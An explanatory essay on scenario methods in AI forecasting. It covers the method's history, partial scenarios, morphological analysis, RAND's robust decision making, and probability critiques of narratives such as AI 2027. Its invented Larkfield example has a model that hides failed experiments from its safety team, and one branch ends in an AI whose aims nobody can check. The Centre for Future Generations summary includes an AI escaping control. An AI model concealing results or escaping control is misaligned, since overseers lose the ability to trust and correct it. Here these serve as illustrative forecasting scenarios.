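# Scenario Methods in AI Forecasting and the Role of Partial Scenarios

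## What a scenario is and what makes it partial

A scenario describes one way the future might unfold, with some explanation of why one event leads to another. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and oil companies and governments followed. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now write them to think through how the technology might develop and affect the world. AI scenarios range from a single paragraph in a survey to year-by-year narratives that took a team a year to write.

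Three terms come up often in these scenarios. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly all such work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and much of the argument about AI's future concerns how long it would last. Writers define these terms differently, so an author whose scenario depends on the arrival of AGI has to explain what would count as AGI.

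A point forecast of when AGI will arrive gives a single date, such as 2032. A probability distribution covers all the possible dates, with perhaps a 20% chance of AGI by 2029, 50% by 2032 and 85% by 2045. A scenario describes how AGI comes about, which neither of these does. It also differs from a plan, which sets out what somebody intends to do, because most of the events in a scenario are outside its author's control.

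### Three questions

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

A scenario that answers the first question is a scenario forecast, a best guess at what will happen. *AI 2027* is the best-known one about AI. Scenario planning addresses the second question. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners typically write a small set of contrasting, plausible scenarios and then test a strategy against all of them. The third question is mostly about what should happen, because someone must first choose the target. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a prescriptive scenario of this kind. Writers can also start from a future they fear and ask what might lead to it, an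 approach that the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* includes under the same heading.

### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The humorist Leo Rosten reportedly suggested the word "scenario", which came from the film business. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) wrote of "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He wanted analysts to get a feeling for branching points, where a critical choice changes what happens next. He also insisted that scenarios were not a tool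 for prediction. Börjeson and colleagues concede that he would have rejected their first category, predictive scenarios, but they keep it because many practitioners use the word that way.

Pierre Wack made the method famous in business while working at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argued that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, and so fail just when a large change is coming. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Shell began experimenting with scenario planning in 1971, and the method's reputation rests on the claim, made largely by Wack and his successors, that it prepared Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, treats much of the later praise as myth-making.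 It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence people, for example by circulating early ones among British and American policymakers to warn them of the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries.

France had its own school, *la prospective*, which served the state before it served companies. Futuribles, a French foresight association, traces it to a 1957 article by Gaston Berger and to the work of Bertrand de Jouvenel from 1960. The national planning commission and the regional planning agency, DATAR, then became its main patrons. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford distinguishes Shell's tradition, which builds on plausibility, from the French one, which builds on preference, and a third, which builds on probability. Computing researchers took up scenarios much later. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues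 (2025) searched ten years of the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and found 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one from 2022 or later. The count covers only academic papers, so it excludes narratives that AI researchers publish on their own websites.

### What can be missing

"Partial scenario" is not a settled term, and specialists do not fully agree on what a complete scenario would contain. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, gathered 405 statements of the form "a scenario is", kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them to produce a composite definition. It describes a scenario as a plausible story about the future that concerns outside forces and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Taken strictly, this would make any story about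 AI that stands alone incomplete, however long it was. But Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on Shell's tradition, which favours sets, and even there the vocabulary of sets and alternatives made up only 21% of the words they analysed. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, examined about 70 scenario studies, assumed that no correct definition exists, and listed fourteen characteristics on which scenarios differ.

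It is more useful to define a partial scenario relative to a full one. A full scenario follows the main actors and causes from the present to a stated end point in consistent detail, and a partial scenario leaves some of that out. It can be incomplete in its time span, scope, causal links, precision or alternatives.

A scenario is partial in time span when it stops before the events that matter to its reader. A story that ends on the day AGI arrives is partial if the reader wants to know what AGI does to employment. Van Notten and colleagues count three to ten years as short-term and 25 or more as long-term, but even a three-year scenario is complete if the decision at hand concerns only the next three years.

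A scenario's scope is the number of actors and sectors it covers. The accounting firm KPMG built scenarios of the Dutch job market from five variables, including employers, employees and information technology, using the equivalent of one half-time employee for a year. VISIONS, a European Commission project on the future of Europe, had about 15 people working for three years and used twelve variables, ranging from consumer behaviour to energy. Critics still found its treatment of politics and the wider world inadequate, so a scenario can only be more or less complete in scope. Kahn accepted narrow scenarios that cover one element of a larger problem, such as how a war ends.

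A scenario can lack causal links in two ways. It can describe a state of the world without the path to it. Van Notten and colleagues call this a snapshot and compare it to a photograph, and a "chain" scenario to a film. Snapshots have a long history. According to Millett, Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric both moved away from Kahn's sequence of events and redefined a scenario as an alternative future state, however it came about. A scenario can also leave out the links between the parts of the state it describes. For example, a Dutch government council's study of risk covered water, food and energy but barely addressed how the three affect one another.

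Precision means giving dates, quantities and probabilities, which authors sometimes leave out on principle. Wack refused to attach probabilities to scenarios because they would then look like forecasts, and his followers added that numbers make scenarios seem more accurate than they are. Millett favours probabilities. In his experience of more than 100 projects, teams drift towards the scenario they find most interesting, often the one that suits the company, and assigning probabilities makes them consider the likely ones too. His evidence is his own experience, mostly with a probabilistic method he helped to develop, and he doesn't compare these teams with teams that didn't use probabilities.

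The last way a scenario can be partial is by following one path and ignoring the alternatives. Writing several scenarios does not always fix this. Van Notten and colleagues found many projects that advertised alternative futures but produced ones that barely differed from the conventional view.

A scenario can be full in one of these respects and nearly empty in another. Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four alternative futures for the American consumer market and gave each a probability, but defined them as end states that didn't need a path leading to them. Wack's team at Shell's French company got four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. They soon saw that describing each scenario in as much detail as a normal company plan would almost quadruple their work, so covering all four meant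 describing each in less detail.

Which missing part matters most depends on the question the scenario is meant to answer. A scenario forecast without dates is hard to check against events. Someone testing a strategy against what could happen needs the alternatives more than the dates. A prescriptive scenario with no path from the present to its target does little more than state a goal.

### One story at three lengths

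The following example is invented. It concerns the automation of AI research at a single company, here named Larkfield. In one sentence:

> By December 2028, AI systems at Larkfield do all the research that its human staff did in 2026.

In one paragraph:

> At the start of 2027, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write nearly all of Larkfield's code, but people still decide which experiments to run. The company records those decisions and trains a new model on them. By autumn, its research leads are accepting most of the model's proposals unchanged. Progress speeds up only a little, because the experiments still have to wait for the same chips. In 2028, the model learns to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, and the queue shrinks. Managers stop replacing researchers who leave. By December, the remaining staff no longer direct the work but read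 reports on it.

And as the outline of a full narrative:

- January 2027: Larkfield has 800 researchers and a million AI chips. Its rival, Tarn, is six months behind. The government tests models before their public release, but it does not test models that a company keeps for its own use.
- October 2027: Larkfield's research leads accept four in five of the model's proposals. Tarn hires two of these people and copies the method.
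- May 2028: The model can now predict large experiments from small ones, and Larkfield gets through a year's worth of its 2026 research in three months. Officials find out and ask for weekly reports.
- September 2028, the branch point: Larkfield's safety team discovers that the model has been hiding failed experiments. The board can halt its research for four months or carry on with closer monitoring.
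- If the board halts: Tarn takes the lead in January 2029. The government, alarmed at the race, imposes the same inspections on both companies. In December 2030, people still approve every new model, and research runs at twice its 2026 pace.
- If the board carries on: Automation is complete by December 2028. Staff can no longer follow the work well enough to check it. In December 2030 Larkfield has a superintelligence, and nobody can establish what it is aiming at.

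| | Sentence | Paragraph | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | One moment | Two years, ending at automation | Four years, to a stated end |
| Scope | One company | One company | Two companies and a government |
| Causal links | None | Why automation comes, and why slowly at first | Also how the others react |
| Precision | An exact date | Rough dates, no quantities | Dates and quantities |
| Alternatives | One outcome | One path | Two paths from one branch point |

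The sentence explains nothing, but it is more exact than much of the paragraph. The outline also adds a condition to the claim in the two shorter versions. Larkfield still automates its research by December 2028, but only if the board makes a particular choice in September.

### What partial scenarios are for

Van Notten and colleagues stress that a simple scenario is not a poor one and can communicate its message better than a complex one, though they cite no test of this. Wack's experience at Shell was more mixed. The first scenarios his group showed to top management covered a wide range of futures, and each was internally consistent, but the managers could not use them. These "first-generation" scenarios, as he called them, put figures on obvious uncertainties without explaining how governments, oil companies and consumers would behave. Yet he thought Shell could not have written its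 later, more useful scenarios without them, because the planners learned from them what they had to understand next.

People now use partial scenarios about AI in five main ways:

- Conditioning a forecast: a forecaster estimates how likely some event is, given that the sentence about Larkfield comes true.
- Testing a claim: a critic looks for a short, plausible story in which the claim turns out false.
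- Opening an exercise: organisers describe a starting situation and leave the players to produce the rest.
- Covering many futures cheaply: a team sketches a range of possibilities in a paragraph each before deciding whether any deserves a full narrative.
- Finding what to study next: an author who cannot explain how one step leads to another has found a question for research.

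## How scenarios about AI are built

Anyone who builds a full scenario writes partial ones along the way. Some methods produce a set of alternatives early and the story last, while others start with a story and may never produce the alternatives. The choice of method therefore largely determines what is missing if the work stops early, whether because the money runs out or because the unfinished work is already enough.

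Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment), recommends building several scenarios because it distrusts single forecasts about AI. It points out that AI experts disagree widely and that their survey answers change with a question's wording. Experienced forecasters have not done much better. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, one analysis found that the site's predictions narrowly beat chance, though another analysis, of different questions, was more favourable. In a later tournament, forecasters with strong track records and subject specialists still disagreed about AI risk after months of debate.

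This is better evidence against forecasts than for scenarios, and Convergence Analysis doesn't propose giving up forecasting. It expects most strategies to work in some futures and fail in others, so someone still has to judge which futures are more likely. Scenarios help by showing which forecasts the choice of strategy depends on.

### The two-by-two grid

The simplest way to get several scenarios is to pick two uncertainties that matter to the decision, take two extremes of each, and cross them to make four boxes. The team names each box and then writes a story for it, as Wack's group did in France with gas supplies and oil liberalisation.

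The grid can have more than two values on a side. Convergence Analysis crosses two existing lists to get nine scenarios. The first, from the economist Anton Korinek, has three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. The second, from the AI company Anthropic, has three possibilities for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which it called optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic.

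A team that stops at this point has nine one-sentence scenarios, such as "AGI arrives in about five years, and making it safe turns out to be very hard". They contain alternatives but no causal links. The team can still use them to check a plan against each one and to find interactions between the two uncertainties. For example, if safety is easy, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in 20 because the benefits come sooner, even though a slower timeline may look better when considered separately.

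The weakness of a grid built on two uncertainties is that somebody has to choose them, and the grid leaves out everything else. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, object that workshop participants consider only the factors they have time for, so some futures never get explored. Adding more factors soon makes the grid unmanageable. A study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield used four variables with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They assessed the law against each variable separately, which left little chance of finding interactions between variables. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through the combinations by hand at around four to six parameters.

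### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more parameters. The team lists them, gives each a few possible values, removes combinations whose values contradict each other, and picks a few contrasting ones from the rest to write up. The following invented example has five parameters. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

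| Parameter | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI does | Little | Most | All |
| Lead of the top developer | Under 3 months | 3 to 12 months | Over a year |
| Weights of the best model | Public | Stolen | Secure |
| Government's role | Light rules | Licensing | State-run project |
| US and China | No agreement | Limited deal | Binding treaty |

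Five parameters with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Checking them one at a time would be tedious, so analysts check pairs of values instead. The five parameters form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of values, which makes 90 judgements. This method saves more work as parameters are added. A sixth would triple the combinations to 729 but raise the number of judgements only to 135.

Suppose the team rejects three pairs of values. A developer can't keep a lead of over a year if its weights are public, because rivals could download them. A state-run project wouldn't publish its weights. A binding treaty needs more than light rules at home to enforce it. Each rejected pair fixes two parameters and leaves three free, so it removes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Together the pairs remove 67 combinations rather than 81, because 12 combinations contain exactly two of the pairs and one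 contains all three. The team still has 176 combinations left.

Consistency checks rarely narrow the list to a few scenarios, so the last step depends on judgement or on a rule for grouping similar combinations. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers surveyed experts about each parameter and used software to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. These scenarios can be no better as predictions than the experts' forecasts. This is a serious concern because Convergence Analysis turned to scenarios out of distrust for such forecasts.

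A team that stops after the consistency check has many alternatives but no order of events within them. One combination that passes the check is a world in which AI does most AI research, the leader is six months ahead, its weights have been stolen, the government runs the project, and the US and China have no agreement. The theft may have alarmed the government into taking over, or the takeover may have come first and made the project a target for spies. A policymaker would want to know which, because the takeover is a remedy for the theft in the first case and a cause of it in the second.

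### Writing forward

A writer working forward starts in the present, describes the next few months or the next year, treats that description as having happened, and then does the same for the next period. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, and *AI 2027* were both written this way.

A short list of variables, with notes on how each affects the others, helps a writer build a scenario. For Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, the list might contain its models' ability, its security, its lead over Tarn, and the government attention it gets. If its security is poor, Tarn copies its methods and the lead shrinks. With a smaller lead, the board is less willing to halt research when the safety team finds a problem. Research then continues, the models improve, and officials have more reason to step in. This is already a one-paragraph scenario, and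 starting from a different variable gives another. The list also helps the writer find branch points, which are most interesting where a few people's decision would change several variables at once, as the board's vote in September 2028 would.

Clarke and colleagues drew a much larger map of this kind, with 26 parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, each with its own sub-parameters. An analyst can represent a strategy as a change to one of the parameters. Convergence Analysis likes this but considers the approach fragile, because so much work has to be right at the start and a causal diagram probably misses much of the problem's complexity.

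If work on a scenario stops early, forward writing leaves the most readable result. The part already written is finished and causally linked throughout, so it is partial only in the time span and alternatives it covers.

### Working backward

A team can also start with the ending and work backward to the present, asking at each step what must have happened just before. Convergence Analysis describes two kinds of ending for AI. A threat model describes an existential catastrophe and the events that lead directly to it, and a theory of victory does the same for avoiding one. Both are partial scenarios because they cover only the end state and the last part of the path.

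Convergence Analysis suspects that theories of victory are more useful for evaluating strategies, because designing a strategy to reach one outcome is easier than designing one to avoid many. It suggests that a good theory of victory should be plausible, guide action, and be sustainable. Sustainability rules out some outcomes that look attractive, such as a world with a low but constant risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

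For example, in Larkfield's better ending, people still approve every new model in December 2030. For that to be true, inspectors must already have been working inside both Larkfield and Tarn, with legal access to models that the companies keep for their own use. But in January 2027, the government tests models only before their public release. So somebody has to change the law in between, before Larkfield's models become too complicated for inspectors to understand.

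If the team stops before it reaches the present, it has a list of conditions for the ending but no evidence that anyone could meet them. In this example, the useful finding, the gap in the law, appeared only at the last step.

### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, combined morphological analysis with forward writing to build a set of scenarios for policymakers. It worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025 and published them in July 2025. The team started with 25 parameters that could change a major decision about AI, such as where to direct billions in investment. It kept the nine that seemed least dependent on one another. It excluded a global economic crisis as too far "upstream", because a crisis would matter mainly by depriving AI companies of funds. It also excluded job losses as too far "downstream", because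 they depend mostly on what AI can do.

The team turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Could they speed up the whole of AI research and development (R&D) at least threefold?
- Are guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone have an alignment method (a way to make AI share its developer's goals) that still works when people can no longer judge the AI's output?
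- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any single developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Are the weights of a very large model public?
- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched big projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed to binding limits on AI development?

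These aren't scenarios yet, but a forecaster could answer most of them, which makes them a useful by-product.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre for Future Generations looked at pairs and triplets of answers and lists four combinations that it ruled out. It dropped futures without automated AI R&D if they had unsolved alignment, because alignment matters less if AI stays weak, or an all-out race between the US and China, because neither government would then care enough to race. It also dropped futures with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement, and futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

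These formal rules reduce the original 512 combinations to 210. Five of the eight combinations of answers on automated R&D, alignment and the US–China race remain, along with seven of the eight on the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement, and three of the four on open models and guardrails. The rules don't affect the question about useful agents, which keeps both its answers, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. This was a bit more than half of the overall reduction. The team then cut the 210 to about ten by discussion, keeping a variation only if it changed what a policymaker should take from the story.

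Some of the rules are also open to question. The Centre says it left out the possibility that open models are harmless "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable set of scenarios. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means that how often open models cause trouble in these scenarios is not evidence of how risky they are. Read literally, the rule about the front-runner also excludes a future in which a Chinese developer is two years ahead, because the leading American developer would then be less than a year ahead of it.

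The team wrote the surviving storylines forward, year by year. Scenarios that began alike shared the same text until some event separated them. A group of 20 experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry. The draft about an arms race had assumed that it would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so the team wrote both. Competitive open models from China, such as DeepSeek's, led to a new ending for another scenario. Late in the process, the team estimated the largest training run and the degree of research automation for each year of each scenario. Computing power for training initially grew 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest.

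The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau:** AI stops improving quickly and settles into useful, narrow applications. It ends with either cheap, widely available AI or a wave of cyberattacks using open models.
- **Big AI:** A few American companies control highly capable agents. In one ending the agents drive growth at the expense of workers, and in the other the companies become powerful enough to defy governments.
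- **Diplomacy:** An AI system escapes its developer's control, and governments start to cooperate. They end up with either an international licensing system or a pause that is starting to break down.
- **Arms race:** The US and China treat AI as a military asset, which leads to war or to a wary balance between rival blocs.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates AI research and progress accelerates to superintelligence. In one ending, people lose control.

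The endings of Plateau depend on a training run that the fictional company FrontierAI begins at the start of 2027, with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and society gets time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases the weights of a similar model four months later, and outsiders have removed that model's safeguards by December 2027. This first split comes from how the technology turns out, whereas Kahn's branching points were critical choices. A policymaker can't choose the result of a training run, but could prepare for both results before it finishes.

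Several of the discarded parameters reappeared in the finished scenarios. Plateau has a looming American recession, the war ending has an invasion of Taiwan that disrupts chip supply, and most of the stories include job losses. The choice of nine parameters therefore determined how the scenarios differed more than what they contained.

The Centre presents the finished scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is. This makes the set look like a two-by-two grid, although the selection used nine parameters. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who wrote the scenarios, say in *Advanced AI* that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. The axes are best treated as a guide for readers.

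The Centre decided against giving likelihoods, to keep attention on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. That leaves the problem Convergence Analysis raised, because a minister whose policy works in three of the five scenarios will need another source to judge whether those three are the likely ones.

### Thousands of cases without a story

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts with a plan and uses a computer to search for the conditions in which the plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward, because analysts usually predict the future first and then choose a plan to suit it. The analysts build a model that turns assumptions into consequences, run it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and then look for what the failures have in common.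 Using a model to explore assumptions rather than to predict is called exploratory modelling.

One of their examples is a water agency in Southern California whose long-term plan did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases that varied six uncertain factors. The agency counted a case as a failure if costs were at least 20% above its best estimate, and 120 cases failed. Statistical analysis showed that the plan was likely to fail only when three conditions occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Just reviewing the plan every five years and adjusting it as needed cut the failures to about 30, and the version the agency chose, which added more recycling and storage, cut them to 25.

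A second example concerned a US law under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The model used to test whether the law saved taxpayers money had 17 uncertain parameters. Thousands of runs showed that two mattered most: how likely a very large attack was, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would cover. Two government agencies had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would cover none of those losses. The law saved money under almost any other assumption.

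Every case in these studies is a partial scenario by design. It gives precise numbers for each assumption and for the result, but it has no characters or events, and it doesn't explain why the rain failed or what anyone did about it. The analysts write something like a story only at the end, when they describe a cluster of failures in a sentence, such as "less rain, drier ground and scarcer imports". That sentence is as short as the description in one box of a two-by-two grid, but the analysts have a much better reason to care about it, because they searched for the conditions that defeat the plan. If they run the model but skip the statistical analysis, they know how often the plan fails but not why.

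The method is harder to apply to AI because it needs a model. Water engineers understand fairly well how rainfall affects supply, but nobody has a comparably tested model of how, say, the theft of an AI system would affect American regulation. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, stresses using several models instead of one, which helps if experts disagree about how the world works. But if all the models are guesses, running them thousands of times mostly shows what those guesses imply. This can still be worth doing because it shows which disagreements would change the decision.

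### When two scenarios count as different

A set of scenarios can be large and still repetitive. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, Carlsen (2024) writes that the great majority of scenarios about sustainable development fit into six familiar types, such as business as usual and regional competition. Carlsen also gives the pairwise distances between five scenarios that climate researchers use. The closest two are 2.2 apart and the furthest two are 5.6 apart, so the closest two add much less variety than their number suggests.

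Abdelwahed and colleagues use a stricter test in Polyscene, software they described in October 2026. An analyst lists the possible events, what each requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses which facts to treat as drivers, and two scenarios count as different only if at least one driver ends with a different value. The program then searches every sequence of events up to a set length and returns one scenario for each ending it can reach. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

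A small example used with the program Polyscene is a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. Its two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, so there are four possible endings. When scenarios are limited to three events, Polyscene finds two. In one, war breaks out, the US resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. The third ending, a divided cartel during a war, takes four events to reach. The war and the split can happen in either order, but both orders end the same way, so the program returns only one of them. It never returns the fourth ending, a united cartel at peace, because Shell already expected that outcome and the program excludes any scenario that merely confirms expectations.

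The researchers then modelled six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, with war or peace between each of the 15 pairs as the drivers. That allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 endings, of which Polyscene could reach eight with five events. Five pairs went to war in at least one scenario. Three of those pairs did fight by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the US), and none of the other ten did. This match is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the researchers built the model after those wars, and they present the comparison only as an illustration. Some paths are also odd. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia.

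That oddity arises because Polyscene distinguishes scenarios by their endings and accepts any plausible path to each. This may be enough for a planner who wants to be ready for every outcome, but one who wants to prevent an outcome, or notice it coming, needs to know the different ways it could arise. Polyscene would count the two stories about stolen weights and a state-run project as one scenario unless the analyst made the order of events a driver.

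The Centre for Future Generations' set of five scenarios would also shrink under this test if its two axes were the drivers. Two axes with two values each allow only four endings, so at least two of the five scenarios would count as the same. The scenarios also differ in other ways that matter, such as whether governments cooperate, so whether a set is diverse depends on which differences the analyst counts.

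### Can a handful of scenarios cover enough?

The Centre's ten endings are a tiny sample of those it could have written. Even if each of its 25 starting parameters were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2²⁵ combinations, or more than 33 million. Uncertainties also interact, as the water agency found, so studying them one at a time could miss a damaging combination. Lempert and colleagues add that a small set of scenarios chosen by hand can look arbitrary or biased to people who didn't choose it.

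This objection is right about coverage, but a planner doesn't need to cover every combination if only a few factors decide whether the plan works. In RAND's two examples, the deciding factors were three out of six and two out of 17. But RAND identified them by running hundreds or thousands of cases, and a team that writes five scenarios has to guess which factors matter.

The water study also gives a rough idea of how much a handful of scenarios can reveal. The original plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, or 60%. If the agency had picked five cases at random, the chance that all five would miss the problem would have been 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The improved plan failed in 25 cases, or 12.5%, so five random cases would have missed the problem 0.875⁵ of the time, or about 51%, and ten would have missed it about 26% of the time. A handful of scenarios is therefore probably enough to expose a bad plan,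 but much less reliable for finding what is wrong with a fairly good one. Scenario writers don't choose at random, and they do better than these odds if they look for trouble in the right places and worse if they keep returning to familiar stories.

This is a good reason to stop more often at the combinations, without going on to write narratives. Full narratives for all 210 combinations that survived the Centre's four rules would take years to write, but a small team could spend a few minutes on each combination, checking whether a proposed policy would obviously fail in it. The team could then write full narratives only for the failures it doesn't understand.

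Generating more combinations of the listed factors doesn't account for factors that nobody has listed. Polyscene's model of shipping through the Panama Canal let ships divert around South America but did not include a railway. When drought restricted the canal, the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by train, which the model could not have produced in any number of runs because rail was not an option in it.

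## What added detail costs and what it buys

Turning a combination of assumptions into a story means adding events, and each added event either lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule, under which two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. The one-sentence scenario about Larkfield, in which AI does all the company's research by December 2028, is therefore at least as likely as the one-paragraph version. If the paragraph comes true, so does the sentence, but Larkfield could also automate its research without recording its staff's decisions.

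The chain rule gives the size of the loss. For two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and for a longer sequence, each new step contributes its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, all ten occur with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the figure is about 12%. A story can therefore consist entirely of likely steps and still probably not happen.

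### How to multiply a scenario down to nothing

Critics sometimes use this arithmetic to dismiss a detailed scenario. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supposed that the darker ending of *AI 2027* depends on eight developments and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. He assumed for simplicity that the eight were independent and got 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

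The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance, but each of the other seven is 50% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04% (1 in 2,560), which is ten million times higher than the figure that assumes independence. That is still small, but a government might well prepare for a catastrophe with those odds. Marcus also makes a better argument, which doesn't require multiplying probabilities. If one development arrives late, everything that depends on it arrives late too. This gives more reason to doubt the scenario's dates than its ending.

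Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky argues that a candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and that people find it hard to adjust enough for this in advance. He adds that forecasters overlook alternative routes to an outcome and prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

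One surprising election can't show that the method usually fails. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could ever be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He asked for more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, reported that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

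Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method more carefully in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and listed ten necessary steps. These included inventing the algorithms (60%), getting running costs below $25 an hour (16%) and avoiding a severe depression (95%). Each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, and the product was 0.4%. They also checked for Yudkowsky's first two errors. They kept the steps general so that few routes could bypass them, and they assumed, for example, that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than we do today.

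Even so, they admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The result is also very sensitive to the estimate for each step. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is about 58%, and if it were 80%, the product would be about 11% instead of 0.4%. A forecaster who is somewhat too pessimistic at every step will therefore greatly underestimate the total probability.

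### The exact path and the class of paths

People who write detailed scenarios usually claim that something like them will happen, but the arithmetic above applies to the exact path. The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, points out that if a scenario is a line through a space of continuous quantities, such as prices or energy use, its probability is zero. Only a range of values can have a positive probability. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) extends this to scenarios over time, saying that people can attach a probability to a cone or family of paths around a single line into the future, but not to the line itself.

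For example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives its fictional company OpenBrain a revenue of $35 billion in 2026. If a real company earned $36 billion instead, nobody would call the scenario wrong. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures".

A class of scenarios with the same ending can be much more likely than any one of them. Suppose a twenty-step story about Larkfield has a 12% chance of happening as written, and there are six other routes to the same ending, each with an 8% chance. If no two of the seven can happen together, the ending has a 60% chance, although any one of the stories will probably be wrong.

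A class may also look quite different from the story chosen to represent it. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms says that *AI 2027* is unrealistically smooth because it follows the most plausible next step each time. Real history includes wars, scandals and unexpected laws. Adding a couple of strange events would make the scenario more realistic overall, but that exact sequence of events would be less likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the later scenario *AI 2040* in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, arguing that some unlikely things always happen, so a future without any would itself be very unlikely.

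Smoothness affects the dates in particular, because Harms expects surprises to cause more delay than acceleration. The most likely single story therefore reaches the event before the median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, but its authors had somewhat later medians. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

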